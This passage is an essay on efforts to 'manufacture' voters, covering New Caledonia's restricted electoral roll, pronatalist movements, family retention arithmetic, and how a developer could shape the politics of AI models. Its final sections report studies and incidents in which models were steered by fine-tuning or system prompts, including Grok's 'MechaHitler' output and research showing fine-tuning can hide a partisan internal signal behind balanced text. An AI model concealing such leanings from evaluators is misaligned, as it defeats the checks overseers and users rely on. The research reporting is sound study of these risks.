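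The other parties signed a supplementary agreement in January 2026, but on 2 April the National Assembly rejected the bill to enact both agreements. Parliament then passed a narrower law in time for the provincial elections on 28 June. The law automatically enrolled 10,575 people born in the territory. An amendment to include the spouses of existing voters failed by one vote, according to Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an analysis sympathetic to independence.

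Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026) gives the final roll as 192,584, so about one voter in eighteen had joined through the new law. Maclellan's *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced* (2026) reports that the main loyalist alliance won 28 of the 40 seats in the Southern Province, but that the balance in Congress stayed close to that of 2019. The collapse in Kanak representation that some had feared did not happen, but one election with a 64% turnout can't show that admitting these voters made no difference.

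In November the FLNKS still opposed both agreements. *Avenir institutionnel* (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, 2026) reports that the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said talks on the territory's status would not resume before Macron's term ended, though the government might still change the law that governs the territory's institutions. People who moved to New Caledonia after 1998 remain off the provincial roll.

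### The case for protecting an existing people

Kanaks and their allies argue that a colonised people's right to decide its future is worth little if the colonising state can first change who lives there. France had been changing New Caledonia's population for a century, and a prime minister had recommended going further. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak member of the National Assembly, calls the restricted roll a tool of peace and denies that it is a privilege for one community.

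The rule also does not divide voters by race. A European who settled in 1985 can vote, and so can her children. In 1983, Kanak leaders accepted that long-settled communities should share in the decision on independence. This was a substantial concession, because Kanaks were already a minority, and they can reasonably say that they did not extend it to everyone who might arrive later.

The two groups also have different things at stake. A teacher from Lyon who cannot vote for the provincial assembly can still vote for the French president, and can go back to Lyon if independence turns out badly. Most Kanaks have no other homeland, so losing a vote on sovereignty harms them more.

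### The case for an equal vote

The excluded residents pay local taxes and obey local laws. By 2024 some had lived in the territory for 25 years, and others had never lived anywhere else. A report by France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale, on that year's reforms argues that the European Court accepted the restriction only because it was transitional. The transition began in 1998 and has no end date, which makes it hard to distinguish from a permanent rule.

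Many people born in New Caledonia could vote on independence but not in provincial elections. The Sénat notes that opponents of adding them to the provincial roll had agreed in 2017 to let them vote on independence. Of the 10,575 people parliament added to the provincial roll in 2026, 4,145 had customary civil status, which almost only Kanaks hold. A rule meant to protect Kanaks had therefore kept thousands of them from voting in provincial elections, perhaps because they could not prove a parent's eligibility.

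A state can also protect a minority without excluding anyone, by giving the minority's region more seats per voter. New Caledonia's Southern Province has one seat in Congress for every 3,984 registered voters, while the mostly Kanak Northern Province has one for every 2,868, so a northern vote carries about 1.4 times the weight of a southern one. This is unequal too, but it gives every enrolled person some say. The advantage also depends on where a voter lives, so a Kanak who moves south to Nouméa loses it and a European who moves north gains it.

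Much of the disagreement is about whether decolonisation is over. If the three referendums ended it, the "local requirements" that justified the rule in Py's case have largely gone. If the boycott left the third vote without authority, decolonisation is unfinished and those requirements still apply, although even then they support a ten-year wait better than a lifelong exclusion.

### Penalising people for how their group arrived

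Almost none of the people the freeze excluded had anything to do with Messmer's plan, since they arrived at least 25 years after his letter or were born after it. The state that had recommended the strategy lost nothing, while people who had moved for a job lost their provincial vote.

A restriction can still be just. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen painting may have to return it because the owner has a better claim, even though the buyer did nothing wrong. Similarly, Kanaks can claim protection from being outvoted without accusing any newcomer of plotting against them. But unlike the buyer, who can ask the seller for a refund, a resident who goes thirty years without a vote gets no compensation.

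The comparison also becomes weaker over time. A newcomer in 1999 could at least have learned the rule before moving. Her daughter, born in Nouméa two years later, didn't choose to move there, and her ties to the place may be as strong as those of anyone her age. Excluding the daughter makes her right to vote depend on when her parents arrived. Letting the mother vote after a long but finite wait, and the daughter at eighteen, would still have stopped a government from moving in voters just before a referendum. The 2026 law fixed the problem for the daughter, but the mother still has no prospect of voting in provincial elections.

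One advantage of a freeze over the hearings in Wasco County is that officials do not have to guess why anyone came. Newcomers add no votes whatever their motives, so a freeze would work equally well against digital minds. However, it removes the reward for settlement only while it lasts. As the excluded population grows, excluding it becomes more unjust, which increases the pressure to open the roll. A government willing to wait could settle its supporters first and demand votes for them a generation later, when the demand would be fair to most of the people concerned.

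## Raising children to win elections: French Canada, Quiverfull and present-day pronatalism

Some religious and political writers have urged their followers to gain power by having more children than their opponents, even though a newborn has to wait about eighteen years to vote and may meet many people in that time who disagree with the parents. By comparison, a newcomer to New Caledonia waited ten years for a provincial vote under the rule that Bruno Py challenged.

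To show that someone is manufacturing voters, a critic needs evidence that people encouraged births in order to gain votes. A high birth rate is not enough, because it can give a group political weight that nobody in it wanted. Most large families have nothing to do with elections. People have many children because they enjoy children, because their religion forbids contraception, or because a farm needs workers. Amish families in North America commonly have six or more children, yet most Amish adults do not vote.

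Accusers often skip that step, sometimes with terrible results. The "great replacement" is a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants who have more children. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* notes that the Christchurch gunman, who murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019, repeated "it's the birthrates" in his manifesto. In Myanmar, Buddhist nationalists warned that Muslims would outbreed the majority. In 2013, officials in Rakhine State reaffirmed a two-child limit that applied only to the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Accusations like these are hard to answer because people who believe in a plot count every birth as proof of it.

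### The "revenge of the cradle"

After Britain took over New France in 1763, most newcomers to Canada came from English-speaking places, and French Canadians became a minority. They kept their share of the population fairly steady for generations by having large families. People came to call this *la revanche des berceaux*, the revenge of the cradle.

According to the demographer Jacques Henripin in *Trois siècles de « grosses familles »* (1994), almost everyone in Canada had large families until about 1870. French-Canadian couples in which both spouses lived until the wife was 50 had eight or nine children on average. Family size then fell quickly among English speakers and slowly among French speakers. From 1890 to 1940, fertility in Quebec was at least 40% higher than in neighbouring Ontario. The gap began to close in the 1920s and had disappeared by about 1960.

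Census figures from Statistics Canada show what happened to each group's share of the national population.

| Ethnic origin | 1901 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 30.7% | 28.7% |
| British Isles | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Other European | 8.5% | 23.0% |

Seventy years is two and a half generations. If French Canadians had kept a 40% advantage in births over everyone else for two of them, with no migration and no change of identity, their share would have risen from 31% to about 46%. It fell slightly, partly because immigrants kept arriving and French Canadians kept leaving. Henripin estimates that between 600,000 and 850,000 people emigrated to the United States from 1830 to 1930, perhaps a quarter to a third of all the children. A 40% advantage in births and a 30% loss to emigration almost cancel out, since 1.4 × 0.7 is 0.98. Many English-speaking Canadians left too, which is one reason the French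 share did not fall further.

There is little evidence that anyone planned this. Henripin accepts every element of the story except the plot itself. He thinks an observer, apparently an English speaker, invented the phrase after the fact. Some nationalists did embrace it, including the Jesuit Louis Lalande, who published an essay under that title in 1918. A 1912 newspaper article, *Where Large Families Abound*, describes an 1890 Quebec law that gave land to the head of any family with twelve or more children. But the gap with English Canada had opened about twenty years before that law, and a reward for the twelfth child gave little encouragement to a couple with five.

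Comparisons with other countries also count against a nationalist explanation. Bouchard and Lalou (1993), in *La surfécondité des couples québécois depuis le XVIIe siècle*, found that several European populations had birth rates at least as high as Quebec's. Quebec stood out in North America only from the late nineteenth century, when French Canadians were slower than their neighbours to adopt contraception. Henripin suspects they were following their priests, who threatened couples with hell for limiting their families, but he admits this is hard to prove. Fournier (1989), in *Pourquoi la revanche des berceaux?*, doubts that the Church caused the high birth rate and attributes it to the kind of social life French Canadians led.

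The advantage did not last. Women born from 1943 onwards had too few children to replace their own generation. Immigration also rose, and by 2016, 22.0% of Canadians had a mother tongue other than English or French, according to Statistics Canada's *The evolution of language populations in Canada, by mother tongue*. In 2021, 22.0% of Canadians had French as their first official language, according to the Government of Canada's *Official Languages and Bilingualism Are at the Heart of Canadian Identity*. The earlier figure of 28.7% measured ethnic origin, so part of the drop may come from the change of definition.

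### Quiverfull and the culture war

Quiverfull is a Christian movement, strongest in the United States, whose members reject all birth control and let God decide how many children they have. The name comes from Psalm 127, which compares children to arrows and blesses the man whose quiver is full of them. Much of the movement's thinking comes from Mary Pride's 1985 book *The Way Home*. The television series *19 Kids and Counting* brought fame to the Duggars, a family with similar beliefs.

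Obedience to God is the Quiverfull movement's main reason for large families, but some of its writers have also hoped for political power. In *A Full Quiver* (1990), Rick and Jan Hess imagined eight million Christian couples having six or more children each. Kathryn Joyce reported in *The Nation* in 2006 that, by their estimate, the Christian right could then number 550 million within a century. The Hesses looked forward to Christian majorities in both houses of Congress and Christian governors in most states.

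The Hesses' hopes depended on almost all the children staying loyal. If one in five left in each generation and took their future children with them, the third generation would be only 51% as large as with no losses.

The actual movement is tiny by comparison. Joyce found no exact count but thought it probably had between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of families. If 20,000 families had eight children each, and all 160,000 children grew up to vote as their parents hoped, they would equal less than 0.1% of the 262 million adults in the United States, and they would be scattered across the country. Some parents also leave. Vyckie Garrison, a mother of seven who published a conservative Christian newspaper in Nebraska, left the movement and started a blog called *No Longer Quivering*.

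Mainstream evangelical writers have brought similar hopes to a larger audience. *Make One for the Team* (Perry and Grubbs, 2025) quotes the megachurch pastor Kevin DeYoung, who in 2020 recommended a "culture war strategy" in which conservative Christians would "have more children and disciple them like crazy". He added that "the future belongs to the fecund", but he also recognized that having more children would not be enough unless they were raised to share their parents' beliefs.

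In 2023, Perry and Grubbs also asked ordinary Americans to rate several reasons for having children from very bad to very good, including to "secure influence for those who share your political views". Among the 1,486 people in their analysis, the best predictor of a favourable answer was Christian nationalism, the belief that American government and identity should be Christian. Once they took this and other views into account, party affiliation made no significant difference. Their survey measured only approval, and it is much easier to approve of a reason than to have another child because of it. Perry and Grubbs suggest asking parents directly why they had their children, but warn that parents might not answer accurately.

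### The pronatalists of 2025 and 2026

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, or policy meant to bring that about. In the United States, a small movement under that name has attracted a lot of attention. Mother Jones counted about 200 people at its NatalCon conference in Austin, Texas, in March 2025. Axios' *The push for women to have more children has a powerful ally* (2025) describes the movement as a mix of Christian conservatives, Silicon Valley technologists, and a few progressives who object to the white supremacists and misogynists among the other members.

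Many of pronatalism's best-known supporters give reasons unrelated to beating a rival party. Elon Musk, in an interview excerpted in KTTZ's *Who are pronatalists* (2025), said that unless birth rates rise, "civilization will disappear". Kevin Dolan, who organises NatalCon, said in a Politico article excerpted in Hot Air's *Wut?* (2024) that falling populations would make economic growth impossible to maintain and that the world was sitting on "the bubble of all bubbles". Vice President JD Vance told an anti-abortion rally in 2025, "I want more babies in the United States of America", according to Carolina Population Center's *Most people in the U.S. want kids but lack societal support*.

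Other supporters hope their side will grow faster than its opponents. In a January 2024 essay called "Yes, We Are (still) Going to Win", the pseudonymous writer Peachy Keenan, whom Perry and Grubbs also quote, celebrated that conservative Christians were having big families while "the libs are staying childfree". A White House spokesman's comment was closer to the government's own view of upbringing. He said parents should be able to raise children "free from the corrosive ideologies and lifestyle preferences of the left", but he was describing how families should live and did not mention future elections.

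In 2025 the pronatalist movement lacked the usual means of pursuing an electoral strategy, if it had one. According to the New York Times article *They Want More Babies* (2025), it had no common platform, no scorecard for politicians' votes and no political action committee to raise and spend campaign money. *“NatalCon” and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist Right* (2025), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, found no plausible plan for raising birth rates by much either.

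Pronatalism was still drawing criticism in late 2026. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem* (2026), the law professor Michelle Oberman describes an "alliance of convenience" between technologists who want more births and religious conservatives who want more marriages and bigger families. She argues that their agenda has so far done little more than make contraception harder to get, and that it will fail. *The Heritage Foundation’s Troubling “Pro-Natalist” Agenda* (Kim, 2026) criticises the influential conservative think tank for blaming feminism for low fertility. *‘Progressive pronatalism’ is an oxymoron* (Otchere, 2026) complains that the left is adopting pronatalist ideas too. Some conservatives want only modest measures. In National Review, *Against Demographic Declinism* (Brown, 2026) argues that a larger child tax credit or cash at birth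 could raise the birth rate a little.

### Do children keep their parents' party or religion?

A group that hopes to gain votes through births needs a high retention rate, the share of children who keep their parents' group membership or political loyalty as adults. Published rates for American political parties range from under half to almost nine in ten, largely because researchers measured different things.

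The high figures for children sharing their parents' politics come from surveys of teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* describes a 2019 survey of 1,811 parents, each paired with a child aged 13 to 17. Of the parents who favoured the Republicans, 81% had a teenager who did too, and the figure for Democratic parents was 89%. Deseret News reports a later survey in which 87% of Republican teenagers and 86% of Democratic ones said they shared their parents' party. But more than half of the teenagers in that survey supported neither party, and these percentages exclude them, including any who had dropped their parents' party.

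Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, found a much lower figure. Across three American studies covering 4,852 parent-child pairs, parents passed on their party less than half the time. In Hatemi and Ojeda's model, a child has to work out which party the parent supports and then want to support it too. In an earlier study by the same researchers, summarised in Pacific Standard's *People Mostly Inherit What They Think Are Their Parents’ Politics*, 31% of the children were wrong about their parents' party. About 22% of all the children had adopted the party they wrongly believed their parents supported, so they had tried to follow their parents but chosen a different party.

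The difference between these estimates matters less for an election than its size suggests. If half the children of a party's supporters follow their parents and the other half split evenly between two parties, 75% vote for that party, and every hundred children add 50 votes to its margin. If 81% follow their parents and the rest vote for the rival, the gain is 62 votes. If only half follow and the rest vote for the rival, there is no gain.

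The evidence about adults is better for religion. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* found that 82% of Americans raised Hindu were still Hindu in 2023–24. The equivalent figure was 77% for those raised Muslim, 76% for Jews, 70% for Protestants and 57% for Catholics. Among those raised with no religion, 73% still had none, up from 53% in 2014. Secular households can therefore be about as good as Protestant ones at passing on their outlook.

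People with a more intensely religious upbringing are more likely to keep their religion. In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that 82% of people raised in the most religious homes had kept their childhood religion, compared with 47% of those raised in the least religious. However, only 24% of people whose childhood experience of religion was mostly negative had stayed, compared with 84% of those whose experience was positive. Some people may remember their childhoods less fondly because they later left, but the figures suggest that parents who push too hard could drive their children out of the religion. Alper and colleagues also found that most people who leave do so by the age of 30, so a survey of teenagers would miss many who leave later.

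### A group with twice as many children

Suppose that a group has *o* members for every person outside it, and that its members have twice as many children as everyone else. For every child born outside the group, 2*o* are born inside it. A share *r* of the group's children stay, which leaves 2*ro* in the group. The others, 2(1 − *r*)*o*, join the rest of the population. The group's ratio to everyone else in the next generation is therefore

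2*ro* / (1 + 2(1 − *r*)*o*)

A group that makes up 10% of the population starts with *o* = 1/9. If every child stays in the group, *o* doubles each generation, to 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 and then 16/9, so the group has a majority of newborns in the fourth generation. The table shows how much longer this takes if some children leave, assuming 28 years per generation.

| Retention rate | First generation with a majority of newborns | Years | Share of newborns in the long run |
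|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Fourth | 112 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | Fifth | 140 | 80% |
| 80% | Seventh | 196 | 60% |
| 70% | Never | – | 40% |
| 60% | Never | – | 20% |
| 50% | Never | – | 0% |

If a group has twice the usual number of children and keeps a fraction *r* of them, its long-run share of the population is 2*r* − 1. It must keep more than three-quarters of them to become a majority, and it shrinks if it keeps fewer than half. At the Protestant retention rate of 70%, it would stop growing at 40% of the population, and at the Catholic rate of 57%, it would stop at 14%.

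In some ways, these figures overstate the group's prospects. Once the group makes up a majority of newborns, those children still cannot vote for eighteen years, and older generations would outnumber them for some time after that. Members would also have to keep having twice as many children for a century or more, whereas French Canadians lost their high birth rate within about forty years, even though they kept their language. The group could grow faster by gaining converts or having children younger. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, a study of how fertility affects attitudes to women's roles, points out that the children of younger mothers reach adulthood sooner.

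The arithmetic also makes most accusations of demographic conquest implausible. Muslims were about 4% of Myanmar's population. Even with twice as many children as everyone else and no one ever leaving the faith, they would have needed five generations, or 140 years, to account for a majority of newborns.

Cost is a further obstacle. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend $233,610 on a child born in 2015 by the time the child turned 18. That is more than 200 times the $1,000 a year assumed earlier for a digital voter. A digital voter could also be ready to vote far sooner. Hardly anyone would pay that much for one vote, so parents, like the Irish landlords, get the vote as a by-product of something they wanted anyway.

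### What extra births have done to public opinion

Differences in family size have some political effect. In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) studied 12,017 American adults surveyed between 2004 and 2018. People with more siblings were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage, mostly because they tended to be more religious and less educated. Because larger families contribute more people to the next generation, Vogl and Freese recalculated the results as if each family counted equally, to estimate what opinion would have been without differences in family size.

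They found that 57% of adults opposed abortion, compared with 53% after the adjustment. For same-sex marriage the figures were 41% and 38%. A shift of three or four points could decide a close referendum. But over the same fourteen years, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25%. People changing their minds and younger generations replacing older ones together moved opinion about ten times as much as the difference in births did.

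It is also unclear which party gains. Vogl and Freese found that the number of children people had did not vary with Republican affiliation. People with more siblings were slightly less likely to be Republicans, because Black Americans tended to come from larger families and overwhelmingly supported the Democrats. Stepman (2026), in *Politics and Parenthood*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, discusses why liberals have fewer children than conservatives. But a gain for one opinion need not be a gain for one party, since someone who opposes abortion may still vote for a Democrat. In Europe, Fieder and Huber, in *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, concluded from surveys of more than 180,000 people that fertility differences were making societies more conservative.

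### Votes that parents cast for their children

One proposal, usually called Demeny voting, would remove the eighteen-year delay by letting parents vote on behalf of their children. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested it in 1986 as part of a set of policies to raise low birth rates. Two parents might each cast half a vote for every child, or one might cast the whole vote.

The idea is older than Demeny. La Grande Conversation's *La natalité, un enjeu profondément politique* (2024) describes a French movement of large families, dating from the early twentieth century, that wanted to replace the individual vote with a family vote. Members of the German parliament proposed votes for children in 2003 and 2008, and Hungary's governing party considered an extra vote for mothers in 2011, but neither country adopted the idea. Vance suggested votes for parents in 2021, while running for the Senate,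 and later called this a thought experiment. According to a reporter's account in Carolina Population Center's *What’s behind the pronatalist movement to boost the birth rate*, people at NatalCon also discussed votes for parents.

The best argument for the proposal is that children have no vote, though government decisions about schools, debt and the climate will affect them for longer than anyone else. In an ageing country, politicians have good reason to favour pensioners over children. Parents already make medical and financial decisions for their children, and most care about their children's future more than any official could. Demeny did not think society should leave children "disenfranchised for some 18 years".

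Opponents reply that letting parents vote on their children's behalf would in effect give some adults more votes than others. A couple with six children would control eight votes, four times as many as a childless couple. Nobody could check whether a father was voting in his daughter's interests or his own, and by sixteen she might strongly disagree with him. If her parents were separated, or one of them had abused her, a court might have to decide who held her vote. Childless people also care about future generations, and they help pay for schools.

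Giving parents their children's votes would have a fairly small immediate effect on elections. About 22% of Americans are under 18. If a group makes up 10% of adults and has twice as many children per adult as everyone else, its children are about 18% of all children. The group's share of all votes would rise from 10% to just under 12%. The gain would come at the next election, though, and the children couldn't vote against their parents' wishes until they turned 18.

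Few couples would have a baby to gain a vote, because raising a child costs over $200,000. A maker of digital minds would have a much stronger incentive if the law treated it as their parent and let it vote on their behalf. It could cast a vote for each new mind immediately, without designing the mind's political preferences.

Lowering the voting age would give at least the older children a say without giving anyone extra votes. In the short run the two reforms might produce similar results for the parties, since more than 80% of the teenagers in Pew's survey favoured the same party as their parents. But a sixteen-year-old with her own ballot could change her mind and vote for a different party.

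## How reliably a maker can design political preferences

Human parents control much of a child's upbringing, yet many children grow up to support a different party from their parents. A maker of digital minds might shape political preferences more reliably, because it would control everything a mind learned before its first election. Today's language models offer some evidence on how much more reliably. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Nobody has shown that these models are minds, but developers, researchers and at least one billionaire have tried to change the models' politics, and other people have measured the results.

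A maker cares about *q*, the share of its voters who support its party on election day. Nobody has measured *q* for a digital electorate. The closest substitutes are models' answers to political surveys and, in one recent test, their choices between real candidates.

### How a model gets its politics

A developer can influence a model's politics in three ways. The first is pretraining, in which a training program adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on trillions of words, mostly from the web. The model picks up opinions from this text along with grammar and facts. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples of good answers. The third is a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the developer can place in front of every conversation. The developer can rewrite these instructions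 in minutes without changing the weights.

Pretraining seems to set a model's initial political positions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open models. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the training text, and most models already held these positions before fine-tuning. Eight issues are not many, and a correlation can't prove that the text caused the positions, though it is hard to think of a likelier cause.

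A maker would find this starting point difficult to change. Ceron and colleagues found similar political positions in datasets that different teams collected separately. A maker who trains on ordinary web text will probably get the web's politics and have to correct them later.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Fine-tuning can shift a model's politics with very little data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had an AI model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 200 questions about economics. The answers were dry and factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set of answers or the other, then asked it about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. An AI judge placed each reply on a political scale from 0 to 100. They repeated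 the experiment with smaller datasets that a business might use.

| What GPT-4.1 trained on | Examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 18.6 points right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 16.8 points left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 13.5 points right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 13.1 points left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 15.2 points left |

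The pattern held when the models had to choose between two options instead of writing a reply, and when judges from three other AI companies rescored the replies. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

But a 19-point shift to the right does not make a model reliably partisan. On a separate set of opinion-survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. Google's smaller Gemma-3 model shifted 4 points to the right or 9 to the left. When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary examples to the training data, the left-leaning shift fell by about half, and the right-leaning shift was clear in only two of ten subject areas.

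A maker trying to win an election would use more data and a more forceful method. In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), researchers trained a larger version of Gemma-3 to speak for political parties. They first fine-tuned it on statements in a party's own voice, then gave it pairs of replies and rewarded it for preferring the partisan reply to a neutral or hostile one. They added the second stage because the model otherwise tended to revert to neutral replies.

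### Instructions and rewording

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how far instructions alone can shift a model's political answers. They wrote 12 political characters, ranging from moderates to a "hardline social authoritarian", and told seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok, to answer as each character. Every model answered 70 questions ten times in each role and ten times without a role, giving 63,700 answers in total.

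The assigned role explained 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social ones. The choice of model explained less than 3%. When the models played hardline authoritarians, their average score fell from 56 to about 6 on a 100-point scale from authority to liberty. The researchers admit they chose roles that were far apart, which guaranteed some variation. But the models could have refused or stayed near the centre, and they rarely did.

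These results seem to conflict with the drift back to neutrality in *Digital Pantheon*. The likely explanation is that Bućan and colleagues made each model pick one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whereas a model writing freely has more room to hedge. Voting is more like picking a label than writing freely.

Bućan and colleagues left the rewording of prompts for later work, but others have tested it. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted for or against real parliamentary motions. Small models sometimes switched sides when the researchers rephrased the request, while larger ones seldom did, and every model's overall leaning persisted. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five ways of prompting nine models on 24 issues and found that changing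 the language moved their positions most. A maker whose voters live in a bilingual country would need to test them in both languages.

Larger models may also be easier to steer. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personal descriptions and found that the larger models' positions shifted further and became more polarised.

### Musk's attempts to fix Grok

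Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on his social network, X. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to New England Public Media (2025), Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of pronatalists. In July, according to Fortune (2025), xAI instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" viewpoints that it could substantiate.

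The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The instructions therefore probably caused most of the slant.

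The instructions also had effects xAI did not want. Early that July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction for a few days. The first correction pushed Grok's answers sharply to the left, and a later one reversed this, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. The next model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's own posts when a user asked for its opinion. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025).

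### Whom would the models vote for?

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races in the American midterms, three times per race. It let the models search the web and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
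| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |

If each answer counted as a vote and each refusal as an abstention, a hundred votes from Grok would add 60 to the Republicans' margin, and a hundred from GPT would add 73 to the Democrats'. These preferences usually held even where most voters favored the other party. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

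These choices depended heavily on the setting. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. The consumer apps from both models' makers also refused the original question. A maker relying on Grok could therefore have gained hundreds of votes or almost none, depending on how the ballot looked and whether the voter could search the web.

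Consistent votes do not prove design either. Musk has openly tried to move Grok to the right, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI wanted GPT to favour Democrats. OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. GPT's leaning may come from its training text or from the websites it found. Grok's searches brought up posts on X in 41% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. A maker might influence a digital voter's choice just by controlling what the voter reads before an election.

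### Governments that want a say

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

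The order applies only to what the government buys, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes, though a company might change its model for everyone to keep a federal contract. The order also takes a political position. Its text, the Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no right-wing equivalent. In *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) makes a similar complaint about Vice President Vance, who warns that the people building AI will push their politics into its answers but seems to make an exception for Musk.

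Neutrality is also difficult to enforce. Agencies can ask a seller for its system prompts and the results of its bias tests, but the guidance tells them to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's weights. These checks could miss a preference that appears only on polling day.

Some governments may get models with the political preferences they want without paying for them. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government on issues where most other models opposed it.

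### Copying a voter who already exists

A maker could also start from a real supporter and build a digital twin, a model meant to answer as that person would. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. Six models fine-tuned on half of the participants predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. They were right about 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without.

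These models, from 2023 and 2024, didn't use each person's own choices, so their twins predicted what a type of person would choose. Twins that use a person's own answers should do better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Their twins were right about 72% of the time. That is better than it looks next to the earlier models' results, because people often contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice. The twins did 88% as well as the people's own earlier answers.

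Twins also tend to be more partisan than the people they copy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that conservative twins opposed price regulation more consistently than conservative humans did. This is a flaw in a research tool, but it would suit a maker, who wants a voter that always supports the party's positions.

Accuracy would matter more if the law let people send a digital twin to vote for them. If the twins' mistakes were random, they would largely cancel out. But if every twin from one supplier erred slightly towards the same party, the supplier could swing a close election without creating any extra voters.

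### Would the answers predict the votes?

A model's survey answers might be as poor a guide to its actions as a person's, who may tell a pollster that they care about the climate and still take three flights a year. Survey answers are a better guide to voting, though, because marking a ballot is much like answering a multiple-choice question. A maker could also test a model in thousands of mock elections before copying it.

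However, a mind can have partisan leanings that its answers don't show. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the classifier could tell which was which about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this partisan signal as the model wrote changed its text. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that fine-tuning can hide such a signal without removing it. When researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a partisan direction, the original model wrote partisan text, but the fine-tuned version still wrote balanced text, even though its internal partisan score had moved just as far.

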